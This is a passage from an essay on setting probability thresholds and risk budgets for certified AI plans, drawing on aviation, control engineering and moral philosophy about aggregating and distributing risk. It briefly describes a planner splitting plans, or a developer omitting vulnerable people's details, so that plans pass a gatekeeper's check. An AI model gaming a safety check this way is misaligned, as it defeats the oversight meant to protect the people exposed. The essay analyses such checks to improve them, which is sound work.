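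Fixing the threshold before bargaining helps weaker parties, because no one can pressure a poor or desperate stakeholder to trade away her safety for a share of the benefits. It also supports Critch's protected disagreement point. If the limit on harming people were negotiable, a strong party could demand a looser one as a condition of cooperating.

A serious objection to fixing the threshold before knowing the benefits is that it may rule out something like the lucrative plan, or a medical system that would save thousands of lives. It may also drive away the most powerful parties. Dalrymple's thesis uses a simplified game-theoretic model to argue that AI developers could rationally agree to use advanced AI only with quantitative guarantees, provided that the work takes less than 15 years and safeguarded systems deliver more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way. If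 a strict threshold made those systems nearly worthless, developers might build AI without guarantees instead, and C would face more danger than under a looser limit.

*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* argues for better bargaining through coalitions of people and AI systems that can negotiate efficiently on a large scale. If A and B could easily negotiate with everyone beside the road, they could seek C's permission and offer something in return. The essay acknowledges that Coase's theorem, the economic theory behind this idea, doesn't establish whether the resulting distribution is fair. A and B must pay for permission if C has a right not to face the risk, but C must pay them to slow down if they have a right to run the lorries. So even perfect bargaining needs a starting limit set outside the bargain.

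It is better to fix a ceiling before A and B bargain, through a process in which people like C have a say, and let A and B negotiate beneath it. The people fixing the ceiling should know roughly how much benefit would be lost under it, but a full trade-off curve would also show A and B which threshold favours them. An assembly could instead see the total benefit and the residents' risk at each threshold, without learning how A and B would divide the gains. In the lorry example, its members would compare totals of 4, 7, 11 and 14. If they chose 10⁻⁴ and the parcel company still wanted to run at 50 km/h, it would have to persuade the assembly, because paying the fruit growers would no longer be enough.

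## Does a threshold for each plan limit the total risk?

A threshold for each plan does not limit the total risk, because it does not limit the number of plans. Suppose AI systems carry out a million independent plans, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a violation. The chance of at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If three million plans each have an independent 10⁻⁶ probability of violating a boundary, the probability of at least one violation is about 95%. A gatekeeper with ε set to 10⁻⁶ would correctly approve every one of these plans.

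### Adding up the risks

Copies of one AI system may well fail together, so it is unsafe to assume that plans are independent. A rule called the union bound does not need that assumption:

P(at least one violation) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here p₁ is the risk of plan 1, p₂ the risk of plan 2, and so on. The sum counts cases in which two plans both fail twice, once for each plan, so it can overstate the true chance of at least one violation but never understate it. If two plans each carry a 4% risk, that chance is 8% if they never fail together, 7.84% if they are independent and 4% if they always fail together. The sum, known as the union bound, is 8% in all three cases.

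For the million plans, the bound is 100%, so it doesn't limit the chance of a violation. The sum of the plans' probabilities is also the average number of plans that will end in a violation, however the failures are related. Here that number is one. If all the plans share a single flaw, the chance of any violation may be only one in a million, but if one occurs, all million plans fail at once.

Plans certified with the same world model can fail together in this way. The earlier figures were a 0.001 chance that the model is wrong and, if it is, a 0.01 chance of violation per plan. Over a million plans, model error then adds ten violations on average, ten times as many as the certificates allow for. That average reflects a 1 in 1,000 chance of about 10,000 violations.

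### What does the limit apply to?

The delivery plan used earlier to explain certificates has a 0.1% risk at each step and a 1% risk overall, so it fails the check when ε is 0.5%. But if the operator submits each step as a separate plan, every step passes, although the robot does exactly the same thing. An honest developer might split a plan this way because short plans are easier to model. A planner that searches for whatever passes the check might do it too.

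A regulator therefore has to fix the unit as well as the number. Imagine a company with 20 AI systems, each of which carries out one plan a day, with 1,000 actions in each plan. A limit of 10⁻⁴ could mean any of the following:

| The limit applies to each | Violations it allows the company per year, on average |
|---|---|
| Action | 730 |
| Plan | 0.73 |
| System, per year | 0.002 |
| Company, per year | 0.0001 |

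(The table counts at most one violation for each action, plan, system or company.)

Control engineers make a similar distinction between limiting the chance of failure at each moment and limiting it over a whole mission. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, give the example of a robotic submarine that maps the seafloor. Its operator wants to limit the chance of losing the submarine during the mission, and a limit for each moment doesn't do that.

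A larger unit is harder to get around but harder to certify, since a proof about a whole year needs a model that stays accurate for a year. It can also be unclear where one system ends and another begins. Ziosi and colleagues list this as an open problem in managing frontier AI risk, because what a model can do depends partly on the tools and other systems connected to it. A limit for each company in each year avoids some of these arguments, but a company could still set up ten subsidiaries and claim ten allowances unless the law counted companies under common ownership as one.

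### Two skiers

A similar difficulty affects moral rules. A rule against killing an innocent person, however much good the killing would do, also needs a probability threshold to be usable. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argue that the threshold makes the rule contradict itself (*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, 2006).

Their example has two skiers coming down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. Under your moral theory, you should shoot a skier who is trying to kill, but you must never shoot one who doesn't know about the danger. You can't be sure which kind either skier is.

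Say that the threshold is 5% and that each skier, independently, has a 4% chance of being innocent. The theory then tells you to shoot each of them. But if you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is:

1 − 0.96² = 0.0784

This is above 5%, so the theory forbids shooting both. The contradiction depends on four premises:

- No benefit can justify knowingly killing an innocent person.
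- When you are uncertain, this prohibition applies if the probability of killing an innocent person is above the threshold. Below it, a large enough benefit can justify the act.
- The threshold applies to a pair of acts as well as to a single act.
- If each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, doing both is right.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, calls the last premise "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The words "whether or not you do the other" exclude cases where the acts interfere. For example, cutting the red or the blue wire alone might defuse a bomb, but cutting both would set it off. The two shots don't interfere in this way.

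Huemer extends the argument to any theory that gives one consideration priority over any amount of another. In one of his examples, a donor thinks that a new artistic masterpiece matters more than any amount of poverty relief, provided that the chance of producing one is above a threshold. Two artists each need $10,000 to keep working, and each has a chance just below the threshold. On the donor's view, each gift is a mistake when considered separately, because the money should go to the poor, but the two gifts are right when considered together, because the combined chance of a masterpiece is above the threshold.

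### Four ways out

In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith by looking at each person's claim separately. Each skier can object to a 4% chance of being wrongly killed, but 4% is below the threshold. No one faces the 7.84% risk, so no one can object to it, and you may shoot both.

This reply fails when several risks fall on the same person. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) describes a patient with three illnesses, each needing its own drug. If each drug has an independent 4% chance of harming her, each risk is below the threshold, but the combined risk is 11.5%. We then have to decide whether to count the treatment as one act or three.

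Huemer raises a more damaging objection. He imagines a soldier who can end a just war in several ways, under a rule that no individual may face more than a 10% risk of being wrongly killed. The rule forbids shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. But it lets the soldier destroy one of ten cities, picked at random by a computer, and kill a million innocent people, because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. Limits on individual risk may still be necessary for fairness, but they don't cap the number of victims.

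Another solution is to judge whole courses of action. Patrick Hawley proposed first ruling out every option whose total risk is above the threshold and then choosing the best of the rest. In the skier case, you would shoot one skier and let the other avalanche kill ten people.

Lee-Stronach objects that this rule can leave you with no permitted option. For example, a doctor has thirty patients who need treatment, and drug A has a 90% chance of curing each one but otherwise does harm. The chance that it harms nobody is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the chance that it harms at least one patient is about 96%. Even a very lax threshold, which tolerates a 95% chance of harming someone, forbids giving drug A to everyone. Drug B is much more likely to harm each patient, and the doctor's rules also forbid using a needlessly dangerous drug. The doctor therefore has no permitted way to treat all thirty, although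 drug A is clearly the best choice for each of them.

Huemer raises a similar problem about criminal trials. Suppose the threshold is 5% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000. After little more than 1,000 convictions at that level, the chance of having punished an innocent person passes 5%, and the courts would have to stop convicting. If juries must count the risks that other juries have taken, each jury needs more certainty than the one before. If jurors count only their own past verdicts, two people on the same jury may need different standards of proof.

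Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, instead applies the threshold only to single choices. If each shot is right, shooting both is right, and their combined risk is irrelevant. Jackson and Smith had asked about a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney answers that the marksman still makes two choices, because he could have shot either skier alone. But if he can only shoot both or neither, he makes a single choice with a 7.84% risk, so the rule forbids shooting. He may therefore kill both skiers with one bullet only if he could also have killed just one of them. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive.

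Tarsney's view also allows risk to accumulate across choices. On his view, someone who makes 1,000 separate choices, each with an independent 1% chance of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others, acts rightly every time, even though the chance that at least one innocent person dies is about 99.996%. Tarsney accepts this because he thinks the alternative is worse. He finds it implausible that one person is allowed to take a risk that another is not, just because the second has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

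The remaining option is to abandon the threshold. Huemer suggests that if a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, a violation with probability p should count with weight p × W. Two risks of 4% then weigh twice as much as one. But a large enough benefit can then outweigh any violation, even one that is sure to happen.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that ordinary expected utility theory can avoid this problem. In the version in Lee-Stronach's thesis, saving a life is worth 10 units. Each additional headache cured adds less value, and the total approaches 10 but never reaches it, so curing any number of headaches is worth less than saving a life. But a 1% chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1 units, while curing 10,000 headaches for certain is worth about 5. The theory can therefore allow small risks without a cut-off.

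The choice of unit matters here too. If the value of curing headaches resets with every choice, someone who gives $1,000 to a headache charity in instalments does more good, by this measure, than someone who gives it all at once. If it doesn't reset, headaches cured long ago reduce the value of curing one today. Lee-Stronach accepts that the solution needs a principled account of when to judge acts separately and when together.

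In any theory that multiplies probabilities by stakes, a very unlikely outcome with very large stakes can also determine what the theory recommends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats this as a problem for nearly every moral view.

For AI plans, Tarsney's approach amounts to keeping a threshold for each plan and accepting the 63% chance of a violation. Penalising expected violations, as Huemer's approach suggests, has the advantage that splitting a plan doesn't reduce the total penalty. But, as with the lorries, a penalty alone doesn't cap the total risk.

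Judging whole courses of action does set a maximum for the total risk. This approach seems strange for a juror's conscience, but much less so for an industry. A fishing quota may keep a boat in port in November because of what the fleet caught in June, and few people find this contradictory. Lee-Stronach also notes that an official may care only about the overall probability when a risk affects everyone equally, as with a nuclear disaster. So the combination of a ceiling and a price that worked for a single plan probably suits the total as well.

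### Dividing a risk budget

A risk budget is a cap that the regulator divides into shares. If Δ (delta) is the total and δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the shares given to each plan, the shares must satisfy:

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ Δ

If every plan stays within its share, the union bound guarantees that the chance of any violation is at most Δ. The sum of the shares only slightly overstates the true chance when Δ is small and failures are independent. If 20 independent plans each use their full share of 0.25%, the shares add up to 5% and the true chance is 4.9%. The sum can overstate the chance more when failures overlap. If the same rare storm would make all 20 plans fail, and nothing else would, the true chance is only 0.25%.

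Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours came from a budget of this kind. Regulators wanted new aircraft to be no more dangerous than existing ones, and they reasoned in three steps:

1. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶.
2. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, which left a budget of 10⁻⁷ for such failures.
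3. An aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, so each received an equal share of 10⁻⁹.

The figure of 100 was an assumption, and the guarantee depends on it. If an aircraft has 500 such conditions and each just meets its limit, the total risk could be five times the budget. The budget is also set per hour, so the expected number of accidents rises with traffic. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, airlines that fly 50 million hours a year would average five such accidents a year, and ten if traffic doubled.

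Aircraft engineers can list an aircraft's failure conditions before it flies, and air traffic grows fairly slowly, but nobody can list the plans that AI agents will carry out next year, and copying a software agent costs very little. If a regulator set each plan's share by dividing the total tolerated risk by a guessed number of plans, a sudden increase in plans could push the risk above that total within weeks. It would be safer to stop issuing shares once they add up to the total.

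### Moving risk to where it helps most

Dividing the allowed risk equally is simple but can be inefficient. Ono and Williams illustrate this with a racing driver who wants to finish quickly while keeping the chance of hitting a wall over the whole race below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall saves a lot of time at a corner but hardly any on a straight. A good driver therefore leaves a wide margin on the straights and takes most of the risk at the corners.

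Their method, iterative risk allocation, finds such a division automatically:

1. Divide the total risk equally among the time steps.
2. Turn each share into a safety margin, and find the best path that keeps outside all the margins.
3. Identify the steps where the path touches the margin. At these steps, a larger share might allow a better path.
4. At every other step, calculate the risk the path actually takes, and reduce the share part of the way towards it.
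5. Divide the risk this frees equally among the steps where the path touches the margin.
6. Find the best path again, and repeat until it stops improving noticeably.

Take a course with three straights, one corner and a total budget of 1%. The path carries a risk of only 0.05% on each straight but uses its whole share at the corner. If each round cuts the unused part of a share by half, and the risk on the straights stays the same, the shares change as follows:

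| | Each straight | Corner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1% |
| After one round | 0.15% | 0.55% | 1% |
| After two rounds | 0.10% | 0.70% | 1% |

No round can make the path worse, because reducing an unused share leaves the current path available and increasing the other shares only adds options. But the method can stop before it finds the best division. In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, a conference paper from the same year, Ono and Williams show that the problem is mathematically well behaved when the system has linear dynamics, bell-shaped disturbances, a convex cost and a total risk of at most 50%. In this common case, a slower method can find the best division, though their faster one may still stop short of it.

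Ono and Williams tested the method in simulation on the robotic submarine, using a real map of the seafloor in Monterey Bay. The submarine had to travel as close to the bottom as possible for 100 seconds, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. They report a substantially better result than an older method that relied on a very conservative bound. Their method was also much faster than one that plans from random samples, which can't guarantee that the limit is met with a finite number of samples. A later paper, *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), applies a similar two-stage approach to a related control problem in which earlier work had kept the shares fixed.

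An AI system running a power grid could use its yearly risk budget in the same way. It might take almost no risk on mild nights and save most of the budget for storms, when a risky switching operation could prevent a blackout. The total risk would stay the same, but more of it would fall on people who live near the lines the system switches during storms.

### Keeping a budget across companies and years

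In the racing example, one planner knows the risk at every step. Sharing a budget among companies is harder, because a company can hide that it doesn't need its whole share. If it expects to lose any unused allowance, it has a reason to take more risk, or to submit looser proofs, so that its share looks fully used.

A market could reduce this problem. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* (Williams and Ono, 2009) proposes one for machines that share a task, such as a fleet of vehicles or the parts of a power grid. Tâtonnement is economists' term for adjusting a price until demand equals supply. If the machines request more risk than the budget holds, the price of risk rises, and those that gain least from taking risk request less. Machines with a common goal have no reason to misreport what they need. But among competing companies, a market would give most of the risk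 to whoever could pay most, so an advertising firm might get more than a hospital. A regulator could reserve shares for public services and auction the rest.

Someone, most naturally a regulator, would also have to record the certified bound, the definition of violation and the period for every approved plan, and add up the bounds. This ledger would show the growth in total risk that companies miss when they compare each new model only with a rival's. But it would cover only approved plans, so the regulator would have to estimate the risk from foreign systems and openly available models and deduct it from the budget before issuing any shares, along with an allowance for errors in the world models. As of December 2026, no regulator appears to keep such a ledger for AI.

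Risk also accumulates under a yearly budget, and over enough centuries a violation becomes almost certain. To keep the total below a fixed figure forever, the yearly shares have to shrink. With a total of 1%, the share could start at 0.5% and halve every year. By the tenth year it would be about 0.001%, and people then might reasonably ask why the first users of AI had used nearly all of the total. A budget for each decade seems more practical, with a smaller total for each new decade as safety methods improve.

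When a plan ends without a violation, its operator may ask for its share of the risk budget back, since that plan can no longer hurt anyone. The regulator should not return it. If it returned the share of every plan that ended safely, operators could run a million plans one after another on a budget of one in a million, and the chance of a violation would again be 63%. *Anton's Game* (Lazar, 2016) examines repeated risky choices, including how sunk costs matter morally.

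For minor and frequent violations, it may make more sense to count the violations that occur. Fleming and Cannon, in *Time-Average Constraints in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, design controllers that limit the average number of violations over a period and respond to those that have already occurred. A warehouse robot that bumped into too many people in the morning could work more slowly in the afternoon. This approach does not suit catastrophes, because even one may be more than society can accept.

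Once the budget is spent, the simplest rule is to approve no more plans until the next period, but stopping can also be dangerous. Lee-Stronach proves that a theory which bans some risky acts regardless of the alternatives must sometimes either give no verdict or reject an option that is at least as good as every other in all circumstances and better in some. In his example, a doctor may never use a certain drug because it is too dangerous. If the only other drug is certain to kill the patient, the ban removes the patient's only chance of survival.

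A gatekeeper with no budget left could do the same to a hospital or a city that depends on an AI system. The regulator should therefore reserve part of the budget from the start to cover emergencies and the risk of handing control back to people. Switching off a system that runs a power grid, for example, is itself a plan that might hurt someone.

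## Is a probability threshold fair to each person who bears the risk?

A regulator can keep the total risk within a budget and still let one household bear all of it. Whether a plan is fair depends on how much risk each person bears, and a single threshold ε can hide this.

### Three plans with the same expected harm

Suppose an AI system will supply a town's waterworks with chlorine for a year, and a violation is a death from escaped gas. The system has three plans to choose from:

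- **Cottage:** Tankers take a lane past an isolated cottage. Its only resident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying.
- **Drones:** Drones carry small canisters over 1,000 people. Each of them has an independent 1 in a million chance of dying.
- **Tank:** One large tank stands beside 1,000 people. It has a 1 in a million chance of bursting, which would kill them all.

| | Highest individual risk | Expected deaths | Chance of any death |
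|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage | 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 10⁻³ |
| Drones | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | just under 10⁻³ |
| Tank | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ |

If the specification limits the chance of any death to 10⁻⁴, only the tank passes. If it caps each person's risk at 10⁻⁵, the drones and the tank pass. If it limits expected deaths, either all three plans pass or none do.

A threshold on any violation, like the one in Dalrymple's sample specification, therefore admits only the plan that could wipe out a neighbourhood. The reason is a simple identity:

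expected deaths = chance of any death × average number of deaths when there are any

For a given expected number of deaths, the chance of any death is lowest when the deaths would all happen in the same accident. An automated search for plans that pass will therefore tend to find ones that expose many people to the same accident. The tank would still pass if a million people lived beside it, even though the expected number of deaths would be one.

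### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Philosophers disagree about whether fairness depends on the risk a person faced beforehand or on what happened to her. Much of the debate concerns the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He compares objections one person at a time, so no number of small objections can outweigh a large one.

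The law professor Barbara Fried (2011) discusses one of Scanlon's examples in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?*. Jones lies trapped under live transmission wires, in severe pain. Hundreds of millions of people are watching a World Cup match, and rescuing him now would interrupt it for twenty minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. But he also thinks a broadcaster may build new transmission towers if it takes adequate precautions and the workers consent, even though some workers will probably suffer as badly as Jones.

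An ex ante test can explain the difference. It multiplies each person's possible loss by its probability, so a worker's objection to the towers is much weaker than Jones's. An ex post test gives full weight to the loss of whoever ends up hurt.

On the ex ante test, the cottage plan is the worst of the three because its resident's objection is a thousand times as strong as anyone else's. The drone and tank plans rank equally because each person's prospects are the same under both.

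Fried argues that neither the ex post nor the ex ante test gives contractualists what they want. Under the ex post test, almost every useful activity has a victim who would have vetoed it, which John Broome called "moral gridlock". Under the ex ante test, people will accept whatever gives them the best prospects. If risks and benefits fall evenly, that is usually also the option with the greatest total benefit, so contractualism ends up adding people's gains and losses together after all.

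Fried accepts that the ex ante test gives distinctive answers when some people face much more danger than others, but she thinks we seldom know enough about individuals to apply it in those cases. That is less of a problem for a verified plan, because a world model detailed enough to calculate the total risk can often calculate the risk at one cottage too.

Some contractualists avoid gridlock by giving an ex post objection full weight only when the harm is foreseeable. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, counts a harm as foreseeable if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. He treats this as equivalent to each of n people facing a risk of about 1/n, but independent risks of that size give only about a 63% chance that anyone is harmed.

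This version has the same fault as a threshold on any violation. If 10,000 towns used the drones, about ten people would die on average and at least one death would be almost certain, so the victims' objections would get full weight. If the towns used tanks instead, the average would still be ten deaths, but the chance of any death would be only 1%. No death would be foreseeable, so the tanks would be easier to justify than the drones.

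### Frick's defence of prospects

The philosopher Johann Frick has developed the ex ante view in most detail. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out his main example before criticising it. A virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

- **The leg vaccine** saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- **The gamble** gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
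- **The selective vaccine** saves 999,000 children in full health and is certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names we know.

The ex post test favours the leg vaccine, because under either of the others some children will almost certainly die. Frick disagrees and considers one child, Ann. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The gamble is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to her and the leg vaccine 8, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the gamble. The same is true of every other child. Afterwards we could tell even the bereaved parents that we had done what was best for their child, given what we knew, which we could not tell the parents of the 1,000 children whom the selective vaccine was certain not to protect.

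The argument also supports the drones over the cottage plan. If clean water is worth more to each resident than avoiding a 1 in a million risk, the town can justify the drones to each of them separately. The town would find it much harder to justify the cottage plan to the person who faces a 1 in 1,000 risk.

Scanlon favoured ex post justification in 1998. He and most other contractualists now prefer the ex ante view or some mixture of the two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism.

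### Known and unknown victims

Rüger objects that Frick's view gives too much weight to whether we know who the victims will be. Suppose a test has shown that the selective vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 children, but a computer fault has destroyed the list of names. As far as anyone knows, each child now has a 99.9% chance of full health. Frick's view therefore permits the vaccine, although it will fail for the same children as it would if the list had survived.

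A harsher example involves a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the 25 strong boxes, leaving those hostages with disfigurements that lower the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are:

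- villain shoots at the weak box: 25/26 × 10 = 9.62
- villain shoots at the strong boxes: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52

Everyone now has better prospects if you let the person in the weak box die. The answer would also reverse if there were fewer than 21 hostages, although no individual's injury would be any different. Rüger thinks contractualists should find this disturbing, because their theory was supposed to stop minor harms to many people from outweighing one person's death.

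I'd expect a defender to accept the result for the opaque boxes, since every hostage would ask for it.

 

The objection is stronger when someone could have found out who was in danger. Suppose the chlorine from a damaged canister is harmless to nearly everyone under the drones but deadly to one resident with severe asthma, whose risk is 1 in 1,000. A world model without medical details spreads that risk over all 1,000 residents and gives each a risk of 1 in a million, so the drones appear to meet a cap of 1 in 100,000. A model with those details would show that the resident's risk exceeds the cap. A developer could therefore meet a cap on individual risk by leaving out the facts that reveal who is most at risk.

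Frick allows ignorance as an excuse only when finding out would be an unreasonable burden. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* goes further and proposes discounting people's complaints by the objective risk they face instead of the risk as it appears to the decision-maker. A regulator could get much of the benefit of either idea by applying the cap to the most vulnerable kind of person likely to be present, such as someone with severe asthma. The developer would then not need anyone's medical records.

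Another of Frick's examples shows why a cap on individual risk is not enough. Jones is trapped in a mine, and the money needed to rescue him could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. The ex ante test favours Jones, because he faces certain death and each of the others would see their risk fall by only two percentage points, even though the safety work would save two lives on average. Rüger replies that there is only about a 60% chance that it would save two or more. With 1,000 other miners, however, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that his theory then gives Jones too much priority. He adds a separate concern for the total loss of life. A specification likewise needs a limit on the expected number of violations as well as a cap on individual risk.

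### A victim who appears while the plan is running

Frances Kamm compares two policies for a town's ambulances. One allows them to speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. The other forbids drivers to brake for a pedestrian when the delay would kill five patients on board. Many people accept the speeding but reject the ban on braking, although both save five lives for each person killed.

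An AI plan could ban an ambulance from braking without anyone intending it. The checker assesses everyone's risk at the start of the year, and an AI-driven ambulance that never brakes might give every resident better prospects than one that does, until a particular person steps into the road.

Fried thinks the common reaction relies on a false contrast between certain harm and mere risk, since even a gun held to someone's head may misfire. The same programme can also look safe or deadly depending on how it is described. A flu vaccine that kills one recipient in a million poses a tiny risk to each person, but giving it to ten million people will kill about ten.

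She is right that no sharp line separates certain harm from risk, but a designer can respond to large differences in risk without one. A pedestrian a few metres ahead of the ambulance faces a danger many thousands of times greater than a random resident did that morning. The specification could require the system to avoid anyone it detects in its path whenever it can, even if the plan would meet its yearly threshold without that rule.

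### Taking part in a fair system of risks

Hansson starts from each person's right not to be exposed to risk. He proposes that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. When you drive, for example, other drivers endanger you, but you endanger them about as much, and you all gain from being able to travel.

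A net gain is not enough to meet the condition. Suppose clean water lowers everyone's yearly risk of death by 2 in 1,000, and the tankers expose the cottage's resident to a risk of 1 in 1,000. She still gains on balance, but her neighbours get twice the net benefit and bear none of the danger. The system might become equitable if the town put its landfill and its substation near other people. The drones come closer to meeting the condition without that arrangement.

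A risk is harder to justify to someone who gets nothing from the plan, like the resident beside the lorry road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern life and dies when aircraft debris falls on him. One reply is that Jeb does benefit from a broader principle that lets people live by their own values even when this puts others at slight risk, because he needs that freedom himself.

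This reply has some force, but if operators can choose how broadly to describe the system, they could justify almost any exposure by citing the benefits of technology in general. AI operators also rarely face a similar danger from the people they endanger, as when a company flies drones over people's gardens. It would be fairer to count only benefits that depend on accepting this kind of risk, and to require the operator to show that the people most exposed receive them.

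### What compensation can repair

Payment is one way to make a risk work to someone's advantage. Endörfer considers a version of the case in which Jeb survives but loses an arm. Ten million people live under flight paths and gain nothing from flying, and each has a lifetime risk of injury of 1 in a million. If $500,000 makes up for an injury, the airlines could run either of two schemes, each with an expected cost of $5 million:

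- pay $500,000 to each person who is injured
- pay 50 cents to everyone at risk, and nothing more to the injured

The two schemes offer risk-neutral people equal prospects, so the ex ante test gives no reason to prefer either. Endörfer finds it callous to tell Jeb that his 50 cents settled the matter.

Defenders of the ex ante view can answer that people are cautious and would prefer the insurance. Endörfer replies that they would accept a somewhat larger payment in advance instead. A calculation supports him, since someone with $600,000 whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth would give up the insurance for about $1.08.

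Another answer is that everyone has a general duty to help Jeb after the accident. Endörfer thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the duty requires help worth $500,000, the ex post view can permit flying too, so the ex ante view loses its main advantage. If the duty requires only emergency care, Jeb remains far worse off than he needs to be.

Endörfer makes a good case for paying the people who are actually hurt, at least when money can repair the harm, so an AI operator should carry insurance for them. But no payment compensates the dead, and a large accident may leave an operator unable to pay anyone. At $500,000 per death, the expected liability is $500 a year under all three chlorine plans, but a burst tank would produce $500 million in claims in one day.

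### Equal risks can mean larger disasters

Spreading a risk evenly seems fair, but it can make multiple deaths more likely. Suppose a plan gives one of two people a 0.2 chance of dying and the other no risk. An alternative gives each of them a 0.1 chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way, but the chance of losing both people depends on how the two risks are related:

| Individual risks | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
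|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 each, independent | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 each, never together | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 each, always together | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Take the independent case, and suppose a regulator judges plans only by how many people die. Let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be the value the regulator gives to zero, one and two deaths. Preferring the equal split then means:

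0.81u(0) + 0.18u(1) + 0.01u(2) > 0.80u(0) + 0.20u(1)

This simplifies to:

u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1)

The regulator would rather take an even chance of no deaths or two deaths than accept one death for certain. Someone averse to catastrophe has the opposite preference, so no regulator who looks only at the number of deaths can both always favour equal risks and be averse to catastrophe. This holds whatever figures are chosen, because replacing independent risks of a + d and a − d with two independent risks of a raises the chance of two deaths by d².

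Keeney (1980) proved the general theorem in *Equity and Public Risk*. He also showed that two common measures, the average risk per person and the expected number of deaths, do not promote equity.

A regulator can avoid the contradiction by valuing a fair spread of risk for its own sake, separately from the number of deaths. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes the fairness of the process that puts people at risk from the fairness of the eventual deaths. The regulator still has to choose, because the equal split carries a 1% chance of killing both people.

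Keeney's theorem also assumes that the risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes, and extends the theorem to dependent risks. In the table, equality raises the chance of two deaths to 10% when accidents always strike both people, but does not raise it when accidents never strike both.

Designers can sometimes ensure that one accident rules out another. If a drone flies over the two houses on alternate days, and the operator grounds it permanently after any death, each resident bears about half the risk and the drone can't kill both in separate accidents.

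### Do people want to avoid catastrophes?

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed surveys on whether people think 100 deaths in one accident are much worse than 100 separate deaths, and found more evidence against this attitude than for it. If most people did hold it, a regulator would have a democratic reason to tolerate some inequality.

In one survey about the London Underground, 67% of 222 people thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse. In another study, participants divided a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, or leave half the islanders with a 5% risk and the other half with a 15% risk. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal risks, although this made a very high death toll slightly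 more likely.

The main exception is an experiment by Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*. They asked whether it was better for one unidentified person out of 100 to die for certain or for all 100 to face independent 1 in 100 risks of death. The second option has a 37% chance of no deaths and a 26% chance of two or more. Of 118 participants, 100 preferred the certain death. In a later replication, 42 of 53 preferred the independent risks.

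These answers are weak evidence about AI catastrophes. The questions were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and many people changed their answers when researchers described the same outcomes as lives saved instead of lives lost. People may also respond less to each additional death as the numbers grow. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein worries that people often neglect very large harms when the chance of them is small. He would give a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths priority over 200 certain deaths, because he thinks the larger loss would harm society much more than a million times as much. The surveys do suggest that regulators can't assume public support for strict limits on large accidents. Regulators need to argue for those limits, for instance by pointing to damage that a death count leaves out.

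### Curves of frequency against number killed

Engineers use a frequency–number curve, or F–N curve, to show large and small accidents together. For each number N, the curve gives the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. These are the societal risk curves that Dalrymple wants to adapt for high-stakes AI. The chlorine plans have the following curves, shown beside one possible limit:

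| Deaths (N or more) | Cottage | Drones | Tank | Limit of 0.01/N² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² |
| 2 | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 | 0 | practically 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |

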